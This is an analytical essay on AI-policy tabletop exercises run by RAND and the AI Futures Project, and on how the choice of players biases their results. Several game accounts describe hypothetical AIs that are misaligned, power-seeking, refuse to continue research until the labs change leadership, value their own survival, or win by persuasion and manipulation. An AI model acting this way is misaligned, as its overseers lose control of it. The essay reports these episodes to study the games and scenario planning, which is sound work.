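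A player may also believe both that the first AGI will bring a lasting lead and that its makers may lose control of it. That player has strong reasons both to hurry and to stop, and could end up on either side.

This is the clearest evidence RAND has published from these games that players' beliefs shape whether they recommend racing. But RAND's analysts work from notes of the discussion, so they learn a player's beliefs and recommendation from the same conversation. A player who arrived wanting to outpace China might cite first-mover advantage to justify a choice already made. RAND could check which came first by asking players about their beliefs before the first briefing. RAND's summary also doesn't give the number of players on each side, so the supporters of an entente could have been a third of every committee or a handful of people in one or two of them.

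If players' beliefs do drive their recommendations, then the choice of players partly decides the result. If RAND's experts happened to suggest mainly people who are convinced that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the rest, players might recommend acceleration in all six runs. That agreement would look impressive but mostly reflect who was invited.

The scenario's design also makes some answers more likely. It opens with a Chinese crash programme, and nobody plays the Chinese government, so a committee never finds out whether Beijing would accept an entente it recommends or how Beijing would retaliate against its countermeasures. The runs are therefore evidence of which policies Americans with certain beliefs would argue for, but not of whether a race or an agreement would follow.

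### Blame in Robot Insurgency

The Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. Players in all four runs argued about who was behind it, because what they wanted to do depended on the answer.

If China was responsible, players considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would deter or pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would have to work with China quickly to lock down networks. Smith and colleagues point out that these responses are incompatible, since a government can hardly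 mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time. Some players looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread around the world, are taking over factories, and don't communicate. In all four runs, players now said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They wished the two governments had set up a back channel beforehand.

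This change happened within the same groups during the same two hours, so differences between players can't explain it. Learning a new fact about the attacker was enough for players to stop treating China as a suspect and start treating it as a partner. Two Moonshots, by contrast, leaves open the deciding questions of how long a lead would last and how dangerous the technology is, so players answer them with what they already believe. These beliefs probably matter most in scenarios like this. A real government facing a rogue AI might never get the certainty that the second briefing provides, and could go on suspecting China for weeks.

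Several other concerns came up in all four runs. Players feared further attacks, which pushed them towards more aggressive responses. They doubted that the government could shut down the most dangerous machines without shutting down everything. In the second turn they looked for ways to attack the rogue AI, from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted backups for critical infrastructure, and at least some players in each run argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI.

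As in the European exercises, the scenario prompted some of this agreement. The organisers ask the players to consider who carried out the attack, how to respond and how to prevent another. RAND's outline of the first turn also already mentions shutting down digital systems.

Concerns that appeared in only some runs are more revealing. The public's reaction came up in two runs, where players disagreed about whether civilians should help by destroying dangerous machines themselves or whether such vigilantes would wreck equipment the country still needed. Players in only one run pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the world's telecommunications, so the government couldn't rely on them to coordinate anything. That problem would undermine much of what every group was planning, and three of the four groups seem to have missed it. This is a good reason for organisers who want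 to find gaps in a plan to repeat an exercise.

Worries about security and civil rights also appeared in two runs. In both, players were "backcasting", or working backwards from the crisis to what the country could have done earlier, and discussing whether to build shutdown switches into many everyday products. RAND includes backcasting only in some runs, so the other groups may have cared just as much about civil rights but never reached the discussion where the subject comes up.

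A similar caution applies to the lists of capabilities and "playbooks" (prepared response plans) that fill much of the report. RAND asks which capabilities players wish they had and which plans the government should write. Players don't have to pay for anything they ask for, and the notetakers also record needs they infer from the discussion. Almost any run will therefore produce a call for more government capability. Having players choose between two expensive capabilities would better show what they value.

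### Larger sets of runs

According to Girven, the team had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times by autumn 2025, with more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that is about 13 players per run. Girven also named Cyber Surprise among the scenarios that RAND planned to write up. Later reports have covered more runs, though not always of a single scenario.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to create, a pandemic follows, and several states and other groups rush to acquire similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether AI merely makes existing biological threats worse or changes them fundamentally. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might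 misuse them, two approaches that would lead to quite different laws.

Players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. This ranking is more informative than an unranked list, but one would expect it from people who had just spent two hours on a pandemic that nobody foresaw. If each run counts as one observation, the finding rests on ten observations rather than 119.

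The largest set of runs combines two scenarios, "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society". RAND held 26 runs in total between April 2025 and May 2026, with people from government, business and civil society. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma et al., 2026) reports that in nearly every run, players warned that AGI could very quickly put whole categories of workers out of a job. It concludes that existing safety nets might not cope, and that the disruption could outpace every tool the government has.

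Agreement across nearly every one of the 26 runs suggests that very different groups find mass unemployment a believable result of AGI. But both scenarios model an AI that severely disrupts the economy, so players were reacting to job losses more than predicting them. The runs also took place over 13 months, during which AI systems improved and the public debate about jobs moved on. Players in later runs may have been more worried because of the news, regardless of the scenario.

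For RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) combined five tabletop exercises with interviews and a review of existing research. They concluded that companies and civil society groups are well placed to help manage AI risks. For example, they suggest that insurers, investors and large buyers could reward developers for safe practices. Because the conclusion draws on all three kinds of evidence, a reader can't tell how much the players contributed to it.

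The European exercises that Shamir and colleagues ran are the nearest RAND has come to repeating one scenario with officials from different governments. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials acted as their own country's cabinet and debated whether to share information about threats only with trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. RAND doesn't say in its summary whether Berlin, The Hague and Paris chose differently, which would be useful to know because this is a real choice about cooperation. RAND also refers to six dominant issues but lists seven, a small error that shows how imprecise a count of themes can be.

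### Comparing officials with analysts

RAND has run the same scenarios with officials, analysts and others, which gives it the kind of material needed to compare player pools, but its published findings don't include that comparison. In Two Moonshots, Predd and colleagues link recommendations to players' beliefs but not to their occupations. Shenk and colleagues, like Sytsma, name the kinds of people who took part but report the views of "participants" or "players" without separating them by group.

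Smith and colleagues come closest, because they show who was in each run. But when they write that a concern came up in two of the four runs, they don't say which two. If the public's reaction came up in the second and fourth runs, which had three principals each, one might guess that experienced leaders think more about public opinion, or less if it came up in the first and third. They also don't list each committee's final advice to the president, so nobody outside RAND can tell whether the officials in the fourth run were more willing to confront China than the analysts in the first.

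RAND could fix part of this by using its existing notes to publish a table of which concerns and recommendations came up in each run. But only one group was made up entirely of officials, and it played last, so its results would still reflect the team's edits to the scenario as well as the players.

Nobody knows what form AGI will take or which parts of life it will affect first, so Smith and colleagues deliberately sought people with different experience to suggest as many problems and remedies as possible. That is why an exercise lasts only two hours and needs no preparation. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page describes the games as portable and time-efficient. Dissimilar groups are better than similar ones for collecting a wide range of ideas, although they are harder to compare.

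Smith and colleagues say that once they have enough runs of a single scenario, they will analyse trends across them to judge which policies are best, and they may also compare different scenarios. They don't say how many runs would be enough. RAND says it has now run hundreds of simulations, while the reports on Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency, Viral Uplift and the two economic scenarios cover 46, so many may still be unreported. More runs would show more clearly which policies players favour, but not whether those policies work.

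More promisingly, future runs of Robot Insurgency may give players a way to identify the attacker quickly, or better-protected infrastructure, so that RAND can see whether this helps them. If RAND assigned groups to the old and new versions at random and changed nothing else, it could measure the effect of faster attribution on players' willingness to confront China or work with it. Including several groups of officials and several groups of analysts in each version would also show whether officials and analysts react differently to the same information.

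## Players' accounts of the AI Futures Project exercises

Less has been published about the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise than about RAND's or Intelligence Rising's. The main public sources are a short description by the organisers and posts by individual players. The posts often explain why one game went as it did, sometimes by revealing facts that were secret during play, such as the AI's goals. But they can't show how often games end that way.

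The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 people. The scenario starts in April 2027 on the timeline of the group's AI 2027 forecast. At that point, an American company has just built an AI that matches the best human programmers but works much faster, and China has stolen a copy. One player acts as the AI, whose abilities grow each round at the pace of the forecast. In the game Adler joined, a dozen people sat around a conference table. One played a president, another played the president's chief of staff, and one man represented the entire AI safety community.

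The project starts the exercise in April 2027 because it considers that the last point in its forecast that comes close to a robust prediction. But the Montréal version starts in January 2028, and another game began about nine months before superintelligence (AI that beats the best humans at everything). A later start leaves players less time to negotiate, so the exercises aren't repeated runs of one scenario.

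### How many games, and how they ended

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* says that about 25 exercises and feedback from more than 100 people informed the forecast. The *About Us* page mentions "more than a dozen" exercises with hundreds of people in one place and over 30 exercises in another. These figures needn't conflict, since 25 is more than a dozen and the team kept running games.

The organisers have published no tally of endings for these games. They say every exercise is different, but most end with the development of superintelligence. Sometimes governments let the leading company take power, and sometimes the AI turns out to be misaligned, with goals its developers did not intend. They report that cyberattacks always happen, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and "a few" games escalate to a third world war. If "a few" means three to five games in 30, which is a guess, a world war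 broke out in 10 to 17% of them. *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2025), a Win-Win Podcast interview with the project's executive director, is described as explaining why "so many" of the games end with one person taking over the world, a phrase that could mean a quarter of them or nearly all.

Superintelligence is common in these endings partly because the rules have the AI improve on schedule unless somebody stops it, so a group that does nothing will normally end up with superintelligence. The other endings depend more on what players do, and a count would be most useful for those.

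The AI 2027 forecast is also not a summary of the games. Kokotajlo's team wrote an ending in which the race continues, then added one in which the leading company slows down, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful path. In both, the United States and China eventually make a deal. Kokotajlo said in *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) that the story could very easily have led to war instead.

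### The AI's goals come from dice

The AI player rolls dice at the beginning of the session, not at the end as in Intelligence Rising, and then pursues the goals the roll assigned. These can be good, bad or mixed. The other players don't know which goals the AI has, so they may spend hours negotiating over a system that already intends to help or replace them.

Mowshowitz (2024), in *AI 92 Behind the Curve*, credited the good ending of one game to this roll. The players had agreed on a pause, and someone who knew only the ending might have credited that, but the pause was too loose to work. Humanity did well because the AI's goals turned out to be close to "true morality". The same human decisions would have ended badly with a misaligned AI, which Mowshowitz considers far more likely in such a scenario.

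Mowshowitz played Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, until Altman lost a power struggle on another die roll and Mowshowitz had to continue as Elon Musk. Although Mowshowitz was very worried about AI, he gave alignment (giving an AI the intended goals) no more attention than he thought Altman would have. He let the company's alignment team have what it insisted on and felt that this was, if anything, generous to Altman. When the company tried to warn the president, the player in that role was busy with geopolitics and didn't respond. Mowshowitz's account is direct evidence that people who fear AI may still race because they think their character would, which the Intelligence Rising record could only suggest.

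Two groups played the game side by side at that conference, with a different person playing the AI in each. Both groups came from the same pool of players, so their games can be compared more reliably than most. If the organisers had also given both AI players the same goals, any difference between the games would have had to come from the players, the facilitation or later rolls.

The roll for the AI's goals doesn't settle how it will behave, because a person has to interpret those goals. Adler's AI valued its own survival above doing right by humanity, which left open whether it would hide, bargain or fight. In another exercise, all the AIs were misaligned, yet they refused to build more capable successors because they doubted they could control them. In a third, the AI wanted humans to flourish but didn't trust the Trump administration, which had taken over the company. It refused to continue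 the research until the labs put people it trusted in charge. The misaligned AIs and the one that wanted humans to flourish therefore slowed progress in much the same way.

Other players given the same goals could have made the opposite choice. A misaligned AI might reason that if it refuses to build a successor, a rival company's AI will build one anyway, which is the same argument that players in human roles use for racing. The outcome then depends on whether the person playing the AI finds that argument convincing.

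Adler also points out that a real superintelligence would probably make better plans than his, so having a person play the AI helps the human side. But the organisers may help the AI by assuming that it becomes extremely good at persuasion. Mowshowitz found that the timing of such abilities greatly affected how the game went. These two distortions work against each other, and nobody knows which is larger.

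### A cautious America and a cautious China

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, played in two of the exercises. In the first, the American government was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the organisers expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one. It regarded both an AI catastrophe and American dominance through AI as unacceptable. The AI labs, the safety community and Europe behaved as the players expected them to in real life, and the AIs won easily.

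Kwa's first game resembled "Plan A" in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that it assumes the government does what the project recommends. The role brief in Kwa's game contained much of the same assumption. The team was told to want a pause and to be good at getting one, so its actions can't show that a real administration would want one. The other players still had to decide whether to join.

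Kwa attributes the different endings to what each country could expect if talks failed. Without a deal, the United States would probably win the race and accept some risk of an AI takeover. China would probably lose, so it was glad to take almost any American offer that gave it a share of the future. When China asked for a pause, it had little to offer. Even if it led on safety and put all its resources into catching up in computing power, the Americans could still ignore it.

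An example shows why American beliefs matter so much. Suppose both governments expect an unrestrained race to leave America in control 60% of the time, China 10% and AI 30%. If a pause removes the danger from AI and each government cares only about its expected share of the future, both gain from any deal that gives America between 60% and 90%. Now suppose the Americans see no danger from AI and think they have a 90% chance of winning. They will refuse anything less than 90%, and China still wants at least 10%, which leaves nothing to bargain over. More fear of AI in Beijing could lower China's demand by at most ten points, while more fear in Washington could lower America's by far more.

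This reasoning is plausible even without the games, but the first game adds an example of American influence. The United States proposed the deal, and China made a counterproposal but couldn't get even an economic partner like Brazil to back it, because Brazil was afraid to oppose the United States. But if the facilitator played the rest of the world, as in the Montréal version, Brazil's fear was the facilitator's judgement. A facilitator who thought middle powers were more willing to oppose the United States might have let China gather support for better terms.

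Kokotajlo, the organiser, agreed that China was in a rough position but thought its player could have been bolder, above all by pressing for a deal early. Kwa relayed this view and added that the late start left China little time. Kokotajlo therefore thinks a different player with the same brief might have changed the result, and he would like to run the scenario again to see whether China can win.

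One run of each version can't show whether the briefs changed the outcome. If the briefs made no difference and humans had an even chance in every game, a win in the first and a loss in the second would still happen one time in four. Chance also sets the AI's goals in each game, and the people may have changed. Kwa's AI in the second game was very power-seeking, though it kept to some ethical limits. It won largely through persuasion, using conflicts between humans to advance its goals. Kwa isn't sure that real AIs will be so persuasive. With a less persuasive AI, the same Chinese government might have survived its failure to get a treaty. War on the Rocks describes a similar problem with language-model players, where a few runs couldn't show whether unstated goals or free-form moves had changed the outcome.

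The comparison also lacks a baseline, a game in which both governments behave as expected. The project has presumably run many such games, but without a tally, outsiders cannot know how they usually end. If the AIs nearly always win them, China's caution made no visible difference, but if humans win half, one defeat is almost no evidence of whether that caution helps or hurts.

### The same format with animal advocates

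*AGI Animals Wargame* describes how Sentient Futures, a charity that works on animals and AI, ran the original exercise once, then wrote its own scenario about farm animals and played it twice. In the second game of that scenario, held in Warsaw in September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement played four rounds in three hours. The organisers chose them for their influence on the movement and gave them roles that matched their expertise.

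All the runs ended with escalation between the United States and China. In Warsaw, a short pause agreement collapsed, China began stockpiling food, and by the last turn a world war looked likely. The players specialised in animal welfare and were supposed to be thinking about animals, but they reached the kind of ending that AI researchers often fear. The organisers said that next time they would force more of the actions to be about animals.

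That is some evidence against the idea that only people who work on AI risk play the race this way. But we can't infer much about how other groups of players would behave from two or three runs by the same organisers, in a format built around an American–Chinese race. The organisers call the results a starting point for discussion and say they were limited by how well players could imagine their characters' views. The AI Futures Project's summary also reports world war in only a few games. The two organisations may have counted wars differently, since Sentient Futures included a game that was still heading for war when play stopped.

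### Who writes about the games

According to the AI Futures Project, past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Kwa, Adler and Mowshowitz, who wrote the detailed accounts, already write publicly about AI and its dangers. A congressional aide who found the game silly, or who played a sensible official in a dull session, has less reason to publish an account and perhaps good reason not to. Mowshowitz heard that the one group with roughly a national security background had a fairly hopeful game, and wanted to know whether that would happen again. One game, reported second-hand, is not enough to show that people with that background play differently.

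Some games take place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it or who was there. Kwa therefore doesn't say which role he played or with whom. The rule makes it easier for officials and company staff to speak freely, but it also prevents readers from checking whether the same person played China twice, or whether a cautious president was a safety researcher or a former diplomat. Readers also can't always tell whether two stories describe the same game. When players swapped stories online about AIs that refused to continue research, they had to work out whether they had played in the same game.

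Strange or dramatic games also make better stories. In the Warsaw game, a frustrated donor tried to assassinate the American president, which people will remember longer than the talks about measuring chicken welfare. If only six of 30 games ended in a surprising way, and somebody wrote up half of those but one in 20 of the others, readers would see about four accounts, three of them surprising, even if nobody exaggerated. The organisers could largely correct this bias by publishing one line for every run with the starting date, the role briefs, the AI's goals and the ending, none of which would identify a player.

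### Why the organisers run them

The organisers mostly value the games for the ideas they produce. They say the exercise has helped them think about how AGI might go, and that working through a whole scenario makes them notice questions they had missed. Kokotajlo told Frazier and colleagues that people who try to write out their vague expectations in detail often find them inconsistent. In the Lawfare interview he recommended "scenario scrutiny", which means looking for where a plan fails by working through what would happen if someone carried it out. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* defends wargames on similar grounds, saying they can't predict the future but can reveal trade-offs.

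A single game can be enough for this purpose. In the Optimal China game, conventional missiles destroyed data centres and with them much of the world's computing power. Taiwan then became more important, because each month of its chip production was a larger share of what remained. If its factories normally add 3% a month to the world's stock and an attack destroys two thirds of that stock, the same output adds 9%. A planner can check this arithmetic without knowing how often such attacks occur in the games.

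But the AI Futures Project also says that working through a scenario can make a possibility seem more or less likely, and it used the exercises to inform a forecast whose stated goal was predictive accuracy. Adjusting a forecast after a game is reasonable when the game reveals a fact or an argument that the forecasters had overlooked, but riskier when an ending seems likely because they have watched it happen many times. The forecasters chose the starting point, the AI's possible goals and how persuasive it could become, and those choices help determine which endings occur.

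## Students, the public, experts, officials and industry staff compared

Many players of AI role-plays work on AI or already worry about its risks. Predicting what a cabinet or company board would do from their games assumes that its members would choose much as these players did. Surveys show large differences in belief between the groups that organisers recruit from. In experiments that gave students, members of the public and officials the same decision, the groups sometimes chose differently, but those experiments were about subjects such as terrorism and bargaining, not AI.

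### What people believe before they play

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults and 1,334 employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The two groups roughly agreed on what AI could already do, but staff expected far more from AI over the next few years.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
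| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (those with jobs) | 75% |
| Think AI could handle four fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% (those with jobs) | Over half |
| Say AI cuts a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |

A player who expects Nobel-level discoveries within four years has more reason than most to think a six-month lead over China would matter. But the survey's main findings cover capabilities and jobs, so we can't infer from them which group would be more afraid of an AI system or more willing to sign a treaty. Anthropic's staff may also differ from people at other AI companies.

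Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of 3,488 US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned. Specialists tend to be more optimistic. In an earlier Pew comparison described in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), over 1,000 people who had published on AI were much more positive than over 5,000 members of the public about its effect on medical care, the economy and education. A member of the public who worries about losing a job may still have no opinion about whether an AI could escape its developers, the danger most AI role-plays are about.

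People who choose to attend an event about AI risk can differ even more from the experts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, who gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered a very similar question, and their median answer was 5%. The wording and answer format differed slightly, and AI had advanced in the meantime, but much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend. An open invitation to an AI role-play is likely to attract a similar audience.

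"AI expert" is also too broad a category to be much use in recruiting. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate coursework or professional experience in machine learning, and sorted them into safety researchers, academics and industry professionals. It asked how familiar they were with safety research and how particular arguments changed their minds. Organisers could borrow both questions, because two engineers with the same job title may react differently to a facilitator's warning if only one has heard the argument before.

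### Why different beliefs can lead to the same move

These differences don't necessarily carry over into a game, because the scenario fixes some of the facts that players disagree about. Someone who thinks AGI is fifty years away still has to act in a world where a company has just built it, so a disagreement about timing that shows up in surveys may hardly matter in the game. Players are also asked in their role briefs to set other beliefs aside, as Mowshowitz did when playing Sam Altman.

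A difference in belief affects players' decisions only if it also crosses the threshold at which they would choose differently. Suppose players vote for a pause if they think the risk of catastrophe is above 10%. The median member of the Harvard audience (about 50%) would vote for it and the median AI researcher (5%) would vote against it. If the pause had smaller downsides and players needed only a 3% risk to support it, both would vote for it, even though the audience member's estimate is still ten times as high. A scenario in which a pause has large downsides will therefore show differences between groups that would not appear if the downsides were small.

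Conversely, players with the same beliefs may act differently because their jobs have taught them different habits. A diplomat and a student might agree about every risk in a scenario, but the diplomat has probably sat through more negotiations in which the other side was bluffing. A survey of opinions about AI would miss this difference, so researchers have to give both groups the same decision and see what they do.

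### Officers and students choose a response to terrorism

Comparisons between these groups are rare because senior people are hard to enlist. Friedman (2025) notes in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* that scholars who study biases in national security decisions often use students or recruited participants instead. One project that did reach senior policymakers took more than two years to run experiments with just over 100 of them, according to UC Merced's *Study*.

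The best-known case for distrusting student players is an experiment on counterterrorism. For *Decision Making Under Conditions of Uncertainty* (2005), Vedlitz, Mintz and colleagues recruited 46 undergraduates from political science courses at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee and 50 officers from a leadership course at the National Defense University. Each person had to recommend a technology for combating terrorism. The four options, listed in Mintz's *The Pentagon computerized process tracing experiment*, were border sensors, environmental monitors, local emergency responders and doing nothing. Participants could look up on a computer how each option rated on military, economic and political grounds, and the software recorded which ratings they opened and in what order.

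The researchers also randomly varied whether people read about the chance that a technology would get funding or the chance that it wouldn't, and whether they were told that the technology would certainly work as designed or that this was uncertain.

Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006) report in *Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World* that more than a third of the students recommended doing nothing, compared with fewer than 10% of the officers. The samples were small, but the gap is too large to be chance. If 16 students and four officers chose to do nothing, which would fit the published shares, the gap is 27 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 42 points.

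Students were also more inclined to compare all the options and choose the best, while officers were more inclined to accept an option once it was good enough. In a two-hour crisis exercise with a prepared list of options, officers might therefore settle on a workable option sooner, while a group of students might still be comparing options when time ran out.

Mintz and colleagues conclude that using students to play national security officials may bias results. That seems right for estimating how many people will act. The reason for the gap between students and officers is less clear, because the two groups differed in age, training, career and probably politics. Some students may also have chosen to do nothing because nothing depended on their answer. An organiser would need to separate these causes to know whether a week of military training would make students play like officers, but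 not to know whether students can stand in for officers.

The experiment is also weak evidence that officers would race to build AI. In it, doing nothing meant leaving the country without a new defence, and no rival could respond. In an AI role-play, a pause may be the most demanding option, because players would have to appoint inspectors and persuade allies. A habit of acting could therefore push an officer towards either a crash programme or a treaty.

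### Experienced negotiators turn down bad offers

In *The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining*, LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues (2014) studied a bargaining problem closer to a treaty negotiation, the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A second player who cared only about money would accept $5 out of $100, since the alternative is zero.

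According to UC San Diego's *Seasoned policymakers drive the fairest bargain of all*, policymakers were significantly more likely than students or people recruited online to reject low offers. They also tended to make higher offers themselves. The policymakers included former members of the US House of Representatives, senior government officials, strategists at large companies and people from think tanks. Those with the most years of experience were the most likely to reject low offers.

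Those who made the higher offers may have cared about fairness, or they may have expected people like themselves to reject anything less. The link with experience could arise because years of negotiating teach people to refuse bad deals, or because people who refuse bad deals have longer careers.

This result is relevant to Kwa's view that China would accept almost any American offer if it expected to lose the race. If experienced diplomats are more willing than other people to reject an insulting offer, even when doing so leaves them worse off, then safety researchers playing China may accept terms that real Chinese negotiators would refuse. Student games could produce too many lopsided treaties, while officials might reach fewer but fairer agreements. This is a guess based on a two-person game over small sums of money, in which nobody had to report to a government.

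Personal traits also affect what kind of treaty people want. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues ran experiments and a survey about international trade for *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation*, and found that more patient people were more likely to prefer treaties with many member countries. Even if two groups in an AI role-play agreed about AI, an impatient group might therefore go straight for a deal between Washington and Beijing, while a patient one might spend its turns bringing in Europe and India.

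However, officials don't always differ from everyone else. In five experiments, Bram gave local politicians, state legislators and members of the public the chance to entrench their own party's power, and all three groups were similarly willing to take it. The most willing were committed ideologues, people who saw their opponents as especially threatening, and politicians in very competitive districts. If perceived threat in AI exercises also predicts behaviour better than holding office does, an organiser would learn more by asking players how threatening they find China than by counting the officials.

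### Average choices and responses to a change

Students can respond to a change much as officials do, even if the two groups make different choices on average. To measure the response, experimenters apply the change, called a treatment, to a randomly chosen part of each group and compare that part with the rest.

Suppose a researcher asks students and officials whether they would speed up AI development to stay ahead of a rival. The researcher also tells half of each group that inspectors can check what the rival is doing.

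| | Race without inspectors | Race with inspectors | Effect of inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40% | 20% | −20 points |
| Officials | 70% | 50% | −20 points |

Estimates of how often officials race would be 30 points too low in both conditions if they were based on the students, but the students match the officials exactly on how much inspectors reduce racing. A government deciding whether to pay for inspections needs that effect, which is in the last column, while a journalist writing that "leaders would race" needs the officials' rates in the second row. If the officials had raced 65% of the time with inspectors, the effect on them would have been only 5 points, and the students would have been a poor guide to the effect as well.

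The Monkey Cage's *In defense of studying college students* (2011) quotes two political scientists who argue that student samples are not a problem in themselves, and that critics should have to prove the harm in a given case. Their reasoning works best for treatment effects. A student sample gives the wrong effect only if the effect depends on some way in which students differ from the people of interest. For example, an announcement of inspections might reassure students and officials equally if both just want to know what the rival is doing, but it will reassure officials less if they have seen inspections fail in other countries.

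Joshua Kertzer's 2022 study *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* measured how often political elites (such as politicians, civil servants or military officers) respond differently from the public or another easily recruited group. Kertzer collected 26 studies that had run the same experiment on both kinds of participant, which gave 162 comparisons of treatment effects. The effects differed significantly in 39 comparisons (24%). With 162 tests, chance alone would produce about eight such results at the usual 5% level. After a correction for this, 19 (12%) remained significant.

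Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, found that this result survived most of their tests, but doubted that it shows students or online volunteers can replace officials in nearly nine experiments out of ten. They removed 23 comparisons that were placebos, had nothing to do with politics or only checked whether people had noticed the treatment, and they combined similar ones. Of the remaining 90 comparisons, 21 (23%) still showed a significant difference after the correction.

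A more serious problem is that most of the treatments had no detectable effect on either group. Only 28 had a significant effect on the public and 30 on the elites. If a treatment moves neither group, the two effects will look alike, but that similarity doesn't show how the groups would respond to something that mattered to them. Elites responded differently to 12 (43%) of the 28 treatments that moved the public. The effects differed in 63% of cases when both groups responded significantly, compared with 7% when neither did.

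These higher percentages probably overstate the general rate. Chance sometimes inflates a treatment's measured effect on the public, and the treatment then looks weaker among elites even if its true effect is the same. Guntermann and Lenz say that the numbers are too small for firm conclusions. Small samples can also hide real differences. With 50 officials and 1,000 members of the public, each group divided equally between two conditions, and with answers split about evenly between yes and no, the two effects would have to differ by about 28 percentage points to be statistically significant. In the table above, a researcher with those samples would usually fail to notice if inspectors changed officials' answers by 5 points instead of 20.

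Kertzer also compared opinions on foreign policy, using 1,504 matched questions from surveys between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between elite and public answers ranged from 0.38 to 0.80, depending on the year, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after adjusting for demographics. So part of the gap seems to come from who becomes a foreign policy leader rather than what they learn in the job. An organiser who can't get officials could get somewhat closer to their views by recruiting players of similar age, education and other demographic characteristics.

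Guntermann and Lenz found a similarly high correlation, 0.87, between the average answers of elites and the public in groups that had received no treatment. The two groups could still have given different answers. If officials were 20 points more willing than the public to use force on every question, the correlation would be a perfect 1. Guntermann and Lenz identify the counterterrorism experiment as one of the exceptions to the general similarity. That experiment also had only about a dozen people in each combination of group and condition, too few to tell whether officers and students responded differently to the framing.

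The Anthropic survey has the same pattern as the table about inspectors, although it wasn't an experiment. Staff expected AI to do much more of their own work than other workers did. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their work also expected higher unemployment, and Sacher and colleagues found the link very similar in strength. The two groups seem to agree about the effects of highly capable AI even though they disagree about how capable it will be. A scenario that specifies how capable AI has become might therefore remove much of the difference between the views of an AI company's staff and those of the public, at least on economic questions.

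Student groups also differ from one another. Lupton (2019), in *The External Validity of College Student Subject Pools in Experimental Research*, ran the same experiment on crisis bargaining between states at three universities to test whether their students were comparable. Organisers of AI role-plays rarely check this, though students from a computer science department and a school of public policy might well produce different games.

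### What experimental wargames can add

All these experiments tested people making decisions individually, whereas people usually play AI role-plays in groups. SIGNAL and Schneider's International Crisis War Game come closer to AI role-plays, because people play through a crisis under controlled conditions and the researchers record who the players are. SIGNAL was designed to study how different kinds of nuclear weapons affect escalation. The International Crisis War Game varied whether a team could attack its rival's nuclear command system with a cyber weapon and whether its own system was vulnerable.

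Their designs measure the effect of a weapon better than that of a player's background. Researchers can assign a cyber weapon at random, so that teams with and without it should be alike in other ways, but they can't do the same with players' backgrounds. If teams with many officers escalate less, the cause could be military experience, age or having played at a military college on a different day.

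Team play makes these groups even harder to compare. The International Crisis War Game had about five players per team, and a team's decision doesn't show how much one member, such as a retired general, influenced it. The 115 teams were divided among four versions of the scenario, or about 29 teams per version. If half of those teams consisted mainly of officials, testing whether officials responded differently to a single version would mean comparing 14 or 15 teams with another 14 or 15. RAND's published runs provide far less data for this comparison, because their committees were mixed and there were no more than ten runs of any one scenario.

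The gap in the evidence is wider for AI. No published experiment seems to have put separate groups of students, officials and AI company staff through the same AI race game while randomly varying the scenario. Least is known about company staff. The surveys show how unusual their expectations are, but the bargaining and counterterrorism experiments didn't study them, and Intelligence Rising's four games at AI companies can't fill the gap without a record of what happened in each.

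### Students playing out real conflicts

The forecasting researcher Kesten Green compared the decisions students reached in role-play with those made in real disputes, rather than with officials' answers. In Green's studies, groups made up mostly of students read a short description of a conflict, took the parts of the people involved and negotiated. The conflicts included a protest by Dutch artists, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over river water.

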